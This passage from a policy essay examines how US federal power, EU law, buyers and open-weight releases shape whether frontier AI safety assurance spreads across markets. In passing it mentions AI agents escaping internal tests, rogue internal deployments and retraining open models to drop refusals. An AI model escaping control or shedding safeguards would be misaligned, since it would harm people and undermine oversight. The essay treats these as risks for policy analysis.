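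The GPT-5.6 case supports him well, because a request was apparently enough to hold the model back. The Fable case supports him less well, because the power to stop that model almost certainly came from export law, which predates the order. The order's provision against creating a licence applies only to its own section on frontier models. The Commerce Department could still have sent its letter if the order had been revoked.

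Ball also expected the government to keep refusing approval until it had some kind of safety standard, but the government lifted the Fable restriction a month before its classified benchmark was due. Approval was therefore easier to get than he feared, though just as hard to predict.

The government has not written a standard, so a developer can't hire an assessor to confirm that it meets one. If the government published a standard and accepted evidence from qualified outsiders, every American developer that wanted to release a powerful model would have a reason to pay for an assessment.

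### How federal purchasing could make the tests compulsory

Tillipman reaches a similar conclusion to Ball's by a different route. She accepts that the order's promise not to require licences may be sincere, but argues that it hardly matters, because the government can demand the same thing as a customer. She describes three ways in which it could do so:

1. Congress can write a standard into purchasing law. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that they complied, other buyers started asking for the same documents, and vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to keep a separate federal version.
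2. The president can issue an order that officials turn into purchasing policy. FedRAMP, the federal scheme for checking the security of cloud services, began as guidance from the White House budget office. It soon became a practical condition of selling cloud services to agencies, and Congress later put it into law.
3. A single agency can put a condition into a single contract, without any new law or general rule.

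The third way can be subtle, because a condition may be either a "floor", which every bidder must meet, or a "discriminator", which improves a bidder's score. Suppose an agency marks bids out of 100 and gives 10 points for taking part in the government's frontier tests. A company that skips the tests and scores 80 on everything else will lose to one that takes them and scores 75. The tests are still voluntary, but any company that wants the contract has a strong reason to take them, and the agency can make them a floor next time.

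Federal conditions can also reach further down the supply chain than Microsoft's, which can stop at the direct supplier. A 2026 Department of Energy clause on "unbiased" AI applies to subcontractors at every tier. Even without such a clause, a contractor that certifies compliance may face a False Claims Act claim if its AI supplier's failure makes the certificate false. The contractor therefore has good reason to write the same duties into its contract with the developer, which may never have dealt with the government directly.

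Tillipman's examples show that voluntary federal schemes can turn into conditions of sale, but that this can take a long time. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors goes back to a 2010 executive order, and industry pushback slowed its rollout for years. When Tillipman wrote in June 2026, officials hadn't yet designed the voluntary scheme for AI developers, and she names no contract that required a developer to join it.

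She worries more that the scheme will become fixed around a threshold nobody outside the government can see. Other buyers would learn little from a classified label, and developers would find it very hard to challenge. She would prefer that CAISI publish a common method and accredit third-party assessors, and that the NSA supply secret threat details in a confidential annex. A hospital or a foreign government could then use results that federal purchasing had paid for.

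### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The federal government has already acted against a supplier that refused its terms. Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. It wouldn't allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that it accept "all lawful use" instead, and Anthropic refused.

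On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the department then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for the company under the first, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The judge found that a supplier enforcing limits on use in good faith didn't fit that description. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the second, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority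 held that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives made no difference.

The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling doesn't bar the company from the federal government as a whole. Anthropic said in September that it was considering further review.

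Anthropic still hadn't dropped its restrictions by then, despite this much pressure, so a large buyer can punish a developer without getting the product it wants. The dispute may have affected other developers more. Tillipman thinks it helps explain why companies welcomed the June order, since they had all seen what could happen to a company that defied the government. She also gives a more ordinary reason, that accepting a voluntary scheme is the best argument against a compulsory one, and the companies' public statements are consistent with both explanations.

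### The September accord and what has followed

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under the one-page text, each company promises to:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
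- set up an internal team to check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator check the same thing;
- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing the controls and making sure someone fixes any problems.

Nobody can enforce these promises. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president described the approach as corporate "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord neither provides for a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single method of testing. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards themselves. The accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

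The list of signatories is still good evidence of the home government's influence. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice and stayed out of the Paris declaration in November, but it promised Washington an outside auditor. Google signed both the Code and the accord but also stayed out of the Paris declaration. However, the accord may have been easier to sign because it leaves the company to decide what outside evaluators need, whereas the Code specifies this and includes access to a version of the model with few safeguards.

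Since October the administration has given the promises dates. A new federal task force adopted its charter on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it asked the president's science advisers to assess AI risks in cybersecurity, in biosecurity, and in the control and accountability of models. The task force has 120 days for its work, which takes it to the middle of February 2027. On 3 December its members met the signatories and agreed the following deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

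| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place; aim to hold the first compliance review by a board committee |

If all six companies meet the first deadline, they will have hired outside auditors a year before the Illinois law requires any developer to do so. What the auditors can find will depend on their contracts. A company could meet the deadline with an audit at AAL-1, the lowest level on the scale Brundage and colleagues propose. The November pilot that OpenAI tied to the accord went little further. Buyers will learn much more from the scope of the contracts and what the auditors are allowed to publish than from the hiring itself.

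### When the home government asks for fewer restrictions

A home government can also use its leverage against a standard that foreign or private buyers want. The Pentagon objected that Claude refused too much. The appeals court read the statute to mean that a developer may become a supply-chain risk by training a model to decline certain tasks, even if it means well. Suppose a European evaluator finds that a model gives useful help with cyberattacks, and the developer trains it to refuse. If the Pentagon had bought the model partly for that ability, the developer could lose its defence business.

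Federal purchasing terms on bias could cause a similar conflict. Skadden (2025) describes a White House plan under which the government would buy only frontier models that reflect "objective truth" and not "top-down ideological bias". The Department of Energy now requires compliance with its "unbiased AI" principles as a condition of award and payment. A federal buyer might think a change introduces bias when a foreign auditor thinks it corrects bias.

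Export controls can hinder assurance more directly, because an assessor needs access to the model. While the June directive was in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let an evaluator in London or Brussels, or a foreign national working for an American assessor, test Fable. The Washington Times reports that developers had already worried that the longer testing period in the draft order might prevent them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests.

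The United States has also put pressure on foreign regulators, for example with the trade threats against the EU that Dias described. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but the timing alone doesn't show that the threats caused the delay. It has kept the rules that matter most for frontier developers, those for general-purpose models, and in August 2026 it began asking American developers about their outside evaluations. So far, the pressure has at most weakened European rules.

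### Why strong powers may not produce a lasting standard

The main reply to this view is that federal policy changes too often to rely on. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's order imposing testing and reporting duties on AI developers, as Linklaters (2026) recounts. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would withdraw Biden's export rule for AI, saying it would have stifled innovation. Ball recalls a draft executive order from late 2025 that dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". About seven months later the same administration shut off a model worldwide over a security worry, then backed down within three weeks and was endorsing self-policing by September.

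Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who welcomed the June order, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year", according to Newsday. Officials also change quickly. Ball says senior officials fired a new head of CAISI, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him. A developer deciding how to test a model it will release in two years can't base its plans on officials who may be gone by then.

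Other sources of demand change more slowly. The Illinois audit duty will remain law until the state legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Companies that ask their suppliers for certificates don't stop because White House policy has changed. States can also resist federal decisions, as California did when it ordered its own review of federal supply-chain labels.

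None of these is completely safe from Washington. Ball says that some of the administration's officials and allies saw state transparency laws as a bigger threat than catastrophic AI risk itself, so a future attempt to override those laws is easy to imagine. Federal policy may also become steadier. Tillipman says that risk schemes written into purchasing rules outlast the administrations that create them, as FedRAMP did. If agencies start to write frontier testing into their contracts in 2027, the argument from instability will be much weaker.

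How much this matters to a demanding buyer abroad depends on whether its demands clash with Washington's. A developer can use one thorough audit to satisfy both the accord and the stricter Illinois law, and can show the same audit to a bank in Frankfurt. Nothing the federal government asked for in 2026 ruled that out, as long as the auditor could lawfully see the model. Limits on what a model will do are far more likely to cause a clash, because one customer may insist on an ability that another wants removed.

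## The view that such standards stay local

A developer may be able to satisfy a demanding customer without changing much for anyone else. Sceptics about the Brussels Effect expect this to be the usual outcome. They point out that few governments have copied the EU's AI rules, that the EU has postponed some of its own requirements, and that certain developers would lose little by ignoring European regulators and cautious corporate buyers.

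### How many countries have copied the AI Act

CEPA found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks similar to the AI Act. Peru had passed two laws that echo the Act, though analysts doubted it could enforce them, and Norway was adopting the Act itself. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had chosen lighter approaches. Since then, one country has dropped out and another has joined.

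| Country | At the time of the count | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Drafting a similar law | The bill is dead and the government has announced no replacement |
| Brazil | Drafting a similar law | The Senate has passed the bill; the lower house has not voted |
| South Korea | Had passed a lighter law | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year |
| Vietnam | Not mentioned | A law that draws on the AI Act has been in force since March 2026 |

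The Canadian bill died in early 2025, according to Mondaq's *Canada's 2026 AI Strategy*. Mondaq's *Canada's National AI Strategy* predicts that the government will rely on privacy law, procurement, standards and certification instead. Canada could therefore still create demand for assurance, but not by copying Europe.

Brazil's AI bill was still waiting for a committee opinion on 5 November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). American pressure is one possible reason. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (2026) reports that in July the United States announced a 25% tariff on some Brazilian goods after an inquiry into digital trade. But on 3 December the lower house passed a different bill, on the market power of large technology platforms, by 311 votes to 160 (The Rio Times' *Brazil Lower House Passes Big Tech Rules* (2026)).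 An American business lobby had complained that this bill was "repeating Europe's mistakes". Deputies were evidently willing to defy Washington on competition, so the tariff can't be the whole reason the AI bill is stuck.

South Korea's law looks more relevant to frontier developers because it sets safety duties for the most capable models. But when it took effect, the government believed that no existing model anywhere met the technical threshold, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), roughly a fifteenth of the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a basic audit.

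Vietnam is the best counterexample, because its law draws on the AI Act's method of sorting systems by risk (Le, 2026, *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*). The government has listed nearly 50 kinds of high-risk system, in fields such as healthcare, education and banking, and each needs a conformity assessment before use. An outside body must assess some of them, while providers can assess the rest themselves (Dang and Le, *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system*). A foreign company whose system needs outside certification must have a business presence or a representative in Vietnam. The rules generally exclude systems whose output a person independently reviews before a decision takes effect, so a provider may be able to avoid the assessment by adding a reviewer.

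Any count of countries that have copied the EU AI Act depends on how closely a law must match it. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* treats Chile as another country that has emulated the Act to a significant extent. Even with such additions, the Act has far fewer imitators than the EU's privacy law.

CEPA gives several explanations for the difference. Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin thinks the Act is too complicated to copy easily, because it combines product-safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute. The Act also makes companies pay for much of the compliance work before they can sell a product. Nearly all governments agree that privacy needs protection, but many expect AI to do more good than harm.

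ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, argues in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) that poorer countries are right not to copy EU-style digital rules, because these raise compliance costs and make it harder for local firms to compete with Western ones. This objection has some force for third-party assessment. A large developer can spread an audit fee over its worldwide sales, while a start-up in Lima or Hanoi may have to pay a similar fee out of a few contracts.

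### Companies that follow the Act without a local law

Companies can apply a standard in countries that haven't made it law, so the de facto Brussels Effect doesn't depend on many governments copying the EU. The best data on this come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined what 2,973 companies around the world disclose about their use of AI. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. American companies are the largest national group among them.

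That percentage represents few companies. Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those frameworks cited the Act. Multiplying the three percentages gives 3% of the sample, or about 96 companies outside the EU. Many of them probably sell in Europe and may have to comply with the Act for those sales, so their citations don't show that they apply it elsewhere. A company can also mention a law in its annual report without letting an outsider test anything.

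The Brussels Times opinion piece *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* presents the same data as a welcome sign that European influence is recovering, but concedes that some American firms responded to earlier EU rules by changing only their European services. The foundation itself describes the effect as "not yet broad-based" and strongest where companies have commercial reasons to go along with the EU.

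### Engler's case for a limited Brussels Effect

Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, made a more precise version of the sceptical case in 2022, when the Act was still a proposal. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, he argued that the Act's effect abroad would vary widely between sectors and applications, because its provisions cover products that companies build and sell in very different ways. Overall, he expected a smaller effect than EU policymakers had claimed.

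He expected the clearest effect on physical products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and cars. Making one version is cheapest, so a manufacturer that adapts its product for Europe will often sell the same thing elsewhere. But foreign manufacturers and governments also help to write the technical standards, through international bodies with close links to the European ones, so the EU can insist on having rules but can't decide their content alone.

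For services such as hiring and credit scoring, he thought the outcome would depend on how local the software is. LinkedIn runs one worldwide network, and its algorithms learn from users everywhere, so it would struggle to confine European requirements to European users. A firm that screens job applications may build a separate model for each employer or even each vacancy, so it could save money by doing the expensive work, such as human oversight, only for its European models.

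Engler also expected most websites to tell visitors worldwide when they are talking to a chatbot, because a short notice is trivial to add. These notices could easily become the Act's most visible effect abroad while making very little difference to safety.

Engler's disagreement with Siegmann and Anderljung, who thought a Brussels Effect likely, is smaller than their conclusions suggest. Engler and Anderljung debated the question in November 2022, and Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"* records Anderljung wondering whether they differed mainly in how they summed up their views. Both expected medical devices to change worldwide, so a patient in Brazil could get a safer device whoever deserved the credit. Engler gave the EU less of that credit because American manufacturers, for whom Europe is the biggest export market, had so much say in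 the rules.

Engler's examples leave open what will happen with frontier models. By his reasoning, a model that one developer trains at great expense and offers worldwide should resemble LinkedIn more than a hiring tool, unless the developer can meet the standard with an add-on for European users. He was sceptical of an early plan to regulate general-purpose models because they have so many uses that he doubted one set of standards would make the risky ones safer. The final Act nevertheless imposed specific duties on developers of these models.

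### When the EU weakens its own demand

A standard is unlikely to spread if the jurisdiction behind it keeps postponing it. The EU has moved its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and makers of older systems may not have to meet them for years after that. A government that meant to follow Europe can now reasonably ask why its own companies should go first. A developer that expected to need an outside assessment can wait to see whether the EU postpones the duties again.

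Even if other countries copied the Act, they would also copy its weaknesses. The EU's power to pass such a law comes mainly from its authority over the single market, so it built the Act on product-safety law, which measures a risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. This works well for a lift that might fall, but much less well for hiring software that slightly lowers every older applicant's chance of an interview. Each decision does little harm, but thousands of them together may shut older people out of a profession. Some harms to rights are hard to quantify at all.

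The Act also leaves a lot to the companies it regulates. Many of its requirements are abstract, and private standards bodies and the makers work out what they mean in practice. Anderljung said in the 2022 debate that some of the most important decisions would depend on single words, such as whether a system's data counts as appropriately "representative". A maker can also declare that its system isn't high-risk without an outsider's agreement.

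A country with few AI experts may adopt the EU's rules unchanged because writing its own would be harder. Its citizens may then assume that a system that meets the European standard respects their rights, and companies will have little reason to look for harms the standard misses. The EU's rules would then have spread without the protection they were meant to give.

These objections are strongest for everyday uses of AI. They are much weaker for outside tests of whether a frontier model can help with a cyberattack, a danger closer to those that product-safety law was designed for. The EU has also kept its duties for general-purpose models and started to enforce them, so the delay has barely affected its demand for assurance from frontier developers.

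Countries that borrow from the Act don't have to copy its timetable either. Vietnam's deadlines for high-risk systems already in operation are March 2027 for most fields and September 2027 for healthcare, education and banking. If both keep to their schedules, Vietnam will require these assessments before the EU does. Vietnam has also added its own rules, including bans that, according to lawyers Le quotes, are so broad that the authorities have wide freedom to interpret them. A law based on the Act can therefore be stricter about outside checks than the Act itself while protecting people's rights less well.

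### Open models, internal use and developers with customers elsewhere

The sceptics' hardest argument to answer is that some developers don't need the demanding buyer's permission or money. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain in *AI regulation* that this is a bigger problem for digital products than for physical ones, because a government can seize cars at a port, but a company can supply software over the internet from almost anywhere. They expect neither the EU nor the United States to impose its AI rules on everyone else, and predict a mixture of separate national regimes and occasional cooperation.

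They also note that such evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies know that governments can respond by extending their laws to conduct abroad. The AI Act already does this to some extent by covering foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. South Korea also requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, but *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) reports that, according to officials, only a handful, such as Google and OpenAI, would probably have to.

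Extending the law in this way helps least with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou releases such a model and a software firm in Jakarta runs it on rented processors. The firm buys nothing from the developer, so it has no contract in which to demand an audit. It can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The AI Act does apply to open models with systemic risk, but if a later test reveals a serious danger, the developer can take down the original file but can't recall the copies.

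A buyer can still make demands of whoever sells a service built on the model. A bank that buys a chatbot from the Jakarta firm can ask for an outside assessment of the chatbot, and the firm has to get one or lose the sale. Engler favoured a similar division in the 2022 debate. He wanted the EU to regulate high-risk uses of open models but not their release, because he thought open release helps science and limits the power of large companies. This works for hiring tools and credit scoring, but it does nothing to stop a criminal who downloads the model and has no customers to satisfy.

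Open release makes testing easier, because an assessor can download the weights and test the model for as long as necessary, without the developer's consent and with the safeguards removed. An evaluator of a closed model may get only four days. But any defect found after release is already in circulation, and an assessor can't learn anything from the weights about the developer's security or its unreleased models. Because an open model is the same file everywhere, a developer that tests it properly before release, perhaps to satisfy European law, improves it for users in every country.

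Systems that a developer uses only internally escape for a different reason. The duty starts only when a system is sold. Lancieri and colleagues describe a similar gap in copyright law. Google scanned books in the United States, where the law allowed it, and then showed extracts to readers in Europe. The scanning might have broken European copyright law if Google had done it there. A frontier developer can likewise do its riskiest work before any rule about European sales applies. The rogue deployments that METR studied would start among internal systems, and a check on the released product would not detect them.

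A duty that applies to the company could cover internal use too. An auditor in Illinois, for example, could examine internal systems if the developer's safety framework includes them. A large customer could also make an audit of the whole company a condition of buying one product. Neither approach would work with a developer that has no customers and little revenue.

These limits can combine, as they do for Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all published the weights of important models, and none of them has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The Act still applies to them if they sell in Europe, but a developer that earns most of its money in China could give up its European sales fairly easily, and Europeans could still download its models.

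The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has better prospects in China, which the certifier BSI names as one of its key markets. A Chinese company can obtain it without opening its models to foreign evaluators, and can show it to customers abroad. The certificate may spread further than any other form of assurance, although it is one of the least informative.

### Whether buyers would switch to an uncertified model

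A strict standard could drive customers to uncertified models if those models are good enough. The price of an audit is unlikely to drive them away. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue, and few customers would notice if the developer passed on the whole amount.

Delay matters more, and its effect depends on how far behind the uncertified rival is. Suppose outside testing takes 20 business days (about a month). If the best uncertified model trails by six months, the audited developer keeps five months of its lead, and a customer who wants the most capable model still has to buy from it. If the rival trails by only three weeks, it reaches the market with a comparable model about a week earlier. Developers of closed models will therefore find a testing period harder to accept as open models catch up.

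Customers have a stronger reason to leave when the standard changes what the model will do. Most people who use a model to write letters will never notice that it refuses to help break into a computer network. But a security firm that attacks its clients' networks to find weaknesses will notice at once, and may download an open model that doesn't refuse. Criminals have the same reason to switch. A developer that follows the standard could therefore keep nearly all its ordinary customers and still lose many of the users whose behaviour the standard was supposed to affect.

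Demanding buyers can still keep their standard. A health ministry that insists on an outside assessment can reject an open model that lacks one, or pay an assessor to test it. But if its competitors or neighbours get good results from cheaper, unassessed models, its staff will ask why they can't use them. Taleb's kosher example lacks this pressure, because people who keep kosher don't give up their rule when a better non-kosher drink comes out.

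### What a standard that misses some developers can achieve

The benefit of a standard that covers only part of the market depends on the type of danger. For errors that do harm in proportion to use, such as bad medical advice, covering most of the market is nearly as good as covering all of it. If audited models handle 90% of medical questions and the audits halve the rate of harmful answers, total harm falls by 45%.

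Accidents at the developers themselves, such as losing control of an internal system, are a less favourable case. Suppose ten frontier developers each have an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is then 18.3%. If a standard halves the risk at nine of them, that chance falls to 10.5%. This is a large improvement, but the developer outside the standard now accounts for almost a fifth of the remaining risk, and its share will be much higher if it is also the most careless.

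Gaps in coverage do the most damage when misuse is deliberate. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it, and will look for the one with the weakest safeguards. Even if nine out of ten models are well tested, that may delay such a person by only a few hours.

The standard can still give people time to prepare if the tenth model is less capable than the others. Suppose outside testers find that a new closed model can discover a certain kind of software flaw, and an open model will be able to do the same six months later. The developer can restrict that ability and warn the companies whose software is at risk, which then have six months to repair it. This helps only if the warning comes early and the companies act on it. Six months would achieve much less against dangers without a quick repair, such as help with biological weapons.

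## Whether developers can give different buyers different levels of safety

A customer who insists on a safety measure helps other customers only if the developer gives it to them as well. The four views differ on whether it will. People who expect the EU or a few large buyers to set the standard assume that keeping a safer version just for those who asked would cost the developer too much, while people who expect standards to stay local assume it would be cheap. Bradford's argument also requires a product that is hard to divide into versions for different buyers. The question matters least to people who think the home government decides, because that government can block every version of a model.

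Developers can easily give different customers different access rules and filters. Training is expensive to vary by customer, and company practices such as security, internal testing and incident handling are nearly impossible to vary.

### Filters, training and company practices

Filters sit between a finished model and its users, so a developer can set them differently for each customer. If two customers ask how to exploit a flaw in a piece of software, the developer's system can look up their accounts, pass one question to the model and block the other. Both customers use the same weights, so maintaining a second setting costs little. Carmakers can do something similar. Siegmann and Anderljung describe how Tesla used a software update to restrict its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Europe, but not elsewhere, after the rules there changed in 2018.

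To give customers different settings, a developer has to be able to tell them apart. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to be cheap, because a good-faith check, such as one of a user's internet address, would probably satisfy the regulator. Telling customers apart is much harder if the regulator tolerates no mistakes. The June directive on Fable 5, for example, became a ban on everyone because Anthropic reportedly couldn't identify foreign users in real time.

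Changes to training, especially early ones, are more expensive to limit to some customers. A rule requiring less biased data, for example, could force a developer to collect new data and train the system again. Adding another customer to a trained foundation model costs comparatively little, but a developer loses much of that advantage if it has to train two models. The second model also needs its own tests and updates. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, is cheaper. A developer could fine-tune a stricter version for one group of customers, but it would have to test both versions and repeat the work with every new release.

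Company practices are the hardest to divide between buyers. Suppose a developer stores copies of its weights in four data centres and has strong security only at the one that serves Europe. A thief can steal the same model from any of the other three. The European buyer gets the protection it asked for only if the developer secures all four, and then every other customer benefits too. Precautions during internal tests are also hard to divide, because the tests take place before a model has any customers, and an AI agent that escapes from a test can attack anybody's systems.

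Some of the EU Code's requirements are of this kind. The Future of Life Institute lists two of them alongside developers' own frameworks. One requires signatories to decide whether to develop, release and use a model according to whether its systemic risks are acceptable. The other requires them to assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the company, and a head of research can't be responsible for only the European share of a training run.

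Developers' paperwork suggests that one set of practices can serve several jurisdictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a single Frontier Compliance Framework that covers both California's transparency law and the EU Code. Anthropic says the framework includes how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the Code but also on the California law.

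Like other frameworks that cite the Code, Anthropic's doesn't show that European law changed what the company does elsewhere. It also applies only to "models that fall under applicable regulatory regimes", so Anthropic could treat a model differently if no such law covers it.

### How a developer chooses between one standard and two

A simple model shows when a developer would rather split its product. The developer has yearly revenue *R* and earns a margin *m* on each dollar of sales. Buyers who demand a safety standard provide a share *s* of the revenue. To qualify, the developer pays a fixed cost *F*, for an audit for example, plus a cost *c* for every dollar of sales that the standard covers. Keeping two versions costs a further *D*. The developer can do one of three things:

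- stop serving the demanding buyers, and lose the profit on their business, *msR*;
- keep two versions, at a cost of *F + D + csR*;
- apply the standard to everyone, at a cost of *F + cR*.

Here is the calculation for an imaginary developer with $50 billion in revenue, a 40% margin, and 10% of its revenue from demanding buyers. The fixed cost is $0.1 billion, and keeping two versions costs $0.3 billion. All these figures are invented.

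| | Cheap standard (*c* = 0.5%) | Costly standard (*c* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Keep two versions | $0.425 billion | $0.65 billion |
| One standard everywhere | $0.35 billion | $2.6 billion |

With the cheap standard, the developer saves money by applying it to all buyers. Extending it to the other 90% of sales costs $0.225 billion, less than the $0.3 billion cost of keeping two versions. With the costly standard, the same extension costs $2.25 billion, so the developer keeps two versions. If it can't, it stops selling to the demanding buyers, because losing them costs $2.0 billion and satisfying them costs $2.6 billion. Everyone else still gets the old product.

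When splitting is impossible, the developer adopts the standard everywhere only if *msR* is larger than *F + cR*, which means the demanding buyers must provide a share of revenue above (*F/R + c*)/*m*. That threshold is 1.75% for the cheap standard, so a very small minority can set it for everybody. For the costly standard it is 13%, which is more than even a tenth of the market can meet.

Varying *c* and keeping the other invented figures the same shows when it matters whether the developer can split:

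| Cost per dollar of sales covered | If the developer can split | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.67% | One standard everywhere | One standard everywhere |
| About 0.67% to 3.8% | Two versions | One standard everywhere |
| 3.8% to 32% | Two versions | Leaves |
| Above 32% | Leaves | Leaves |

Indivisibility helps undemanding buyers only in the second row. Above 3.8%, it makes no difference to them but hurts demanding buyers, who would have got a safer version if the developer could have made one just for them. Indivisibility therefore leads developers to apply cheap standards to every buyer and to avoid costly ones.

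Filters, training and company practices differ mainly in *D*, the cost of maintaining a separate version. If a separate filter setting cost only $10 million to maintain, the developer would split even for the cheap standard, because splitting would cost $135 million and applying the standard to everyone would cost $350 million. If a second training run and the work that follows from it cost $3 billion, the developer would apply the cheap standard to everyone and leave the market rather than meet the costly one. Most company practices could not be maintained in two versions at any realistic cost.

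### What raises or lowers the cost of a standard

An outside assessment is mostly a fixed cost, so a developer that has one done for some buyers can extend it to others at little extra cost. Human oversight, by contrast, tends to require more people as the number of users grows. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators. A developer that had to provide human reviewers for its European customers would save a lot by not providing them elsewhere.

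A developer can also confine a delay to one region at little cost. Suppose that waiting a month for outside tests costs the imaginary developer 2% of a year's sales in each market where it waits. Waiting worldwide would cost $1 billion, and waiting only in the demanding market would cost $0.1 billion. The developer doesn't need a second version of the model, because it can launch the same one later in that market.

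The standard can also change how much the developer sells, an effect the simple model counts only as part of *c*. *c* falls, and may become negative, if customers outside the EU take compliance as a sign of quality, but rises if the standard makes the product less useful to them. Customers and staff may also object if a company openly sells a less safe version outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung mention the criticism of Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and think AI companies may be especially exposed to similar complaints.

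A developer that adopts a strict standard alone may lose customers to a laxer rival, but it loses far fewer if the few other large developers adopt it at the same time. Google and Facebook, for example, both applied the EU's code on online hate speech worldwide. Frontier AI has few leading developers, so they could do the same, although Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice shows that they don't always adopt the same standards.

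Whether a developer sells different products in different markets can also affect other countries' laws. A company that already follows EU rules everywhere has some reason to want its competitors bound by them, and may lobby for similar laws abroad. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, warns that companies may instead lobby against European rules if they find them too cumbersome or can deal with them by selling different products.

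### AI features that Europeans get late or not at all

Large companies can easily treat Europe differently, as recent product launches show. In June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, but said it would not offer the new version on iPhones or iPads in the EU. The decision stems from a dispute over the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms, which requires Apple to give rival assistants access to its devices.

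Apple (2026) argued that such access would be dangerous for users. It offered to build an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants could reach the same features more safely. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU straight away and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the European Commission refused. According to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*, a Commission spokesman said that Apple had simply asked for an exemption from its duties, and that the decision to withhold the product was "Apple's and Apple's only".

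By early November neither side had given way. *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* reports that Apple still didn't offer the assistant on iPhones, iPads or watches in the EU and had no launch date, though it had been available there on Macs since September. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* says the launch included the UK but not China, where Apple was also working through regulatory requirements. Apple could therefore vary what it offered by device as well as by country.

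This looks like the "leave" option in the model, but Apple withheld only the new Siri and can go on selling iPhones in Europe, which provided nearly 27% of its sales in the previous year. It risks only the profit from customers who would have bought a phone, or a more expensive one, because of the assistant. A regulator whose market provides a quarter of a company's sales may therefore have little power over a single feature.

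The case is weaker evidence about safety assurance. The DMA would oblige Apple to help its competitors, which gives Apple a commercial reason to resist that an outside safety test would not give it. Apple also proposed a separate arrangement for Europe before it withheld the product. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) describes the proposal as a solution specific to the EU. If the Commission had accepted it, Europeans would have got a different version from other customers.

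Two other companies have also launched AI products in the United States before Europe:

- Google blocked Gemini Spark, a feature that runs errands on the web, in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. Constantin (2026), in *Google adds three features to its AI plans*, reports that it gave no reason. Neither Switzerland nor the UK has adopted the AI Act, so the Act can't be the whole explanation.
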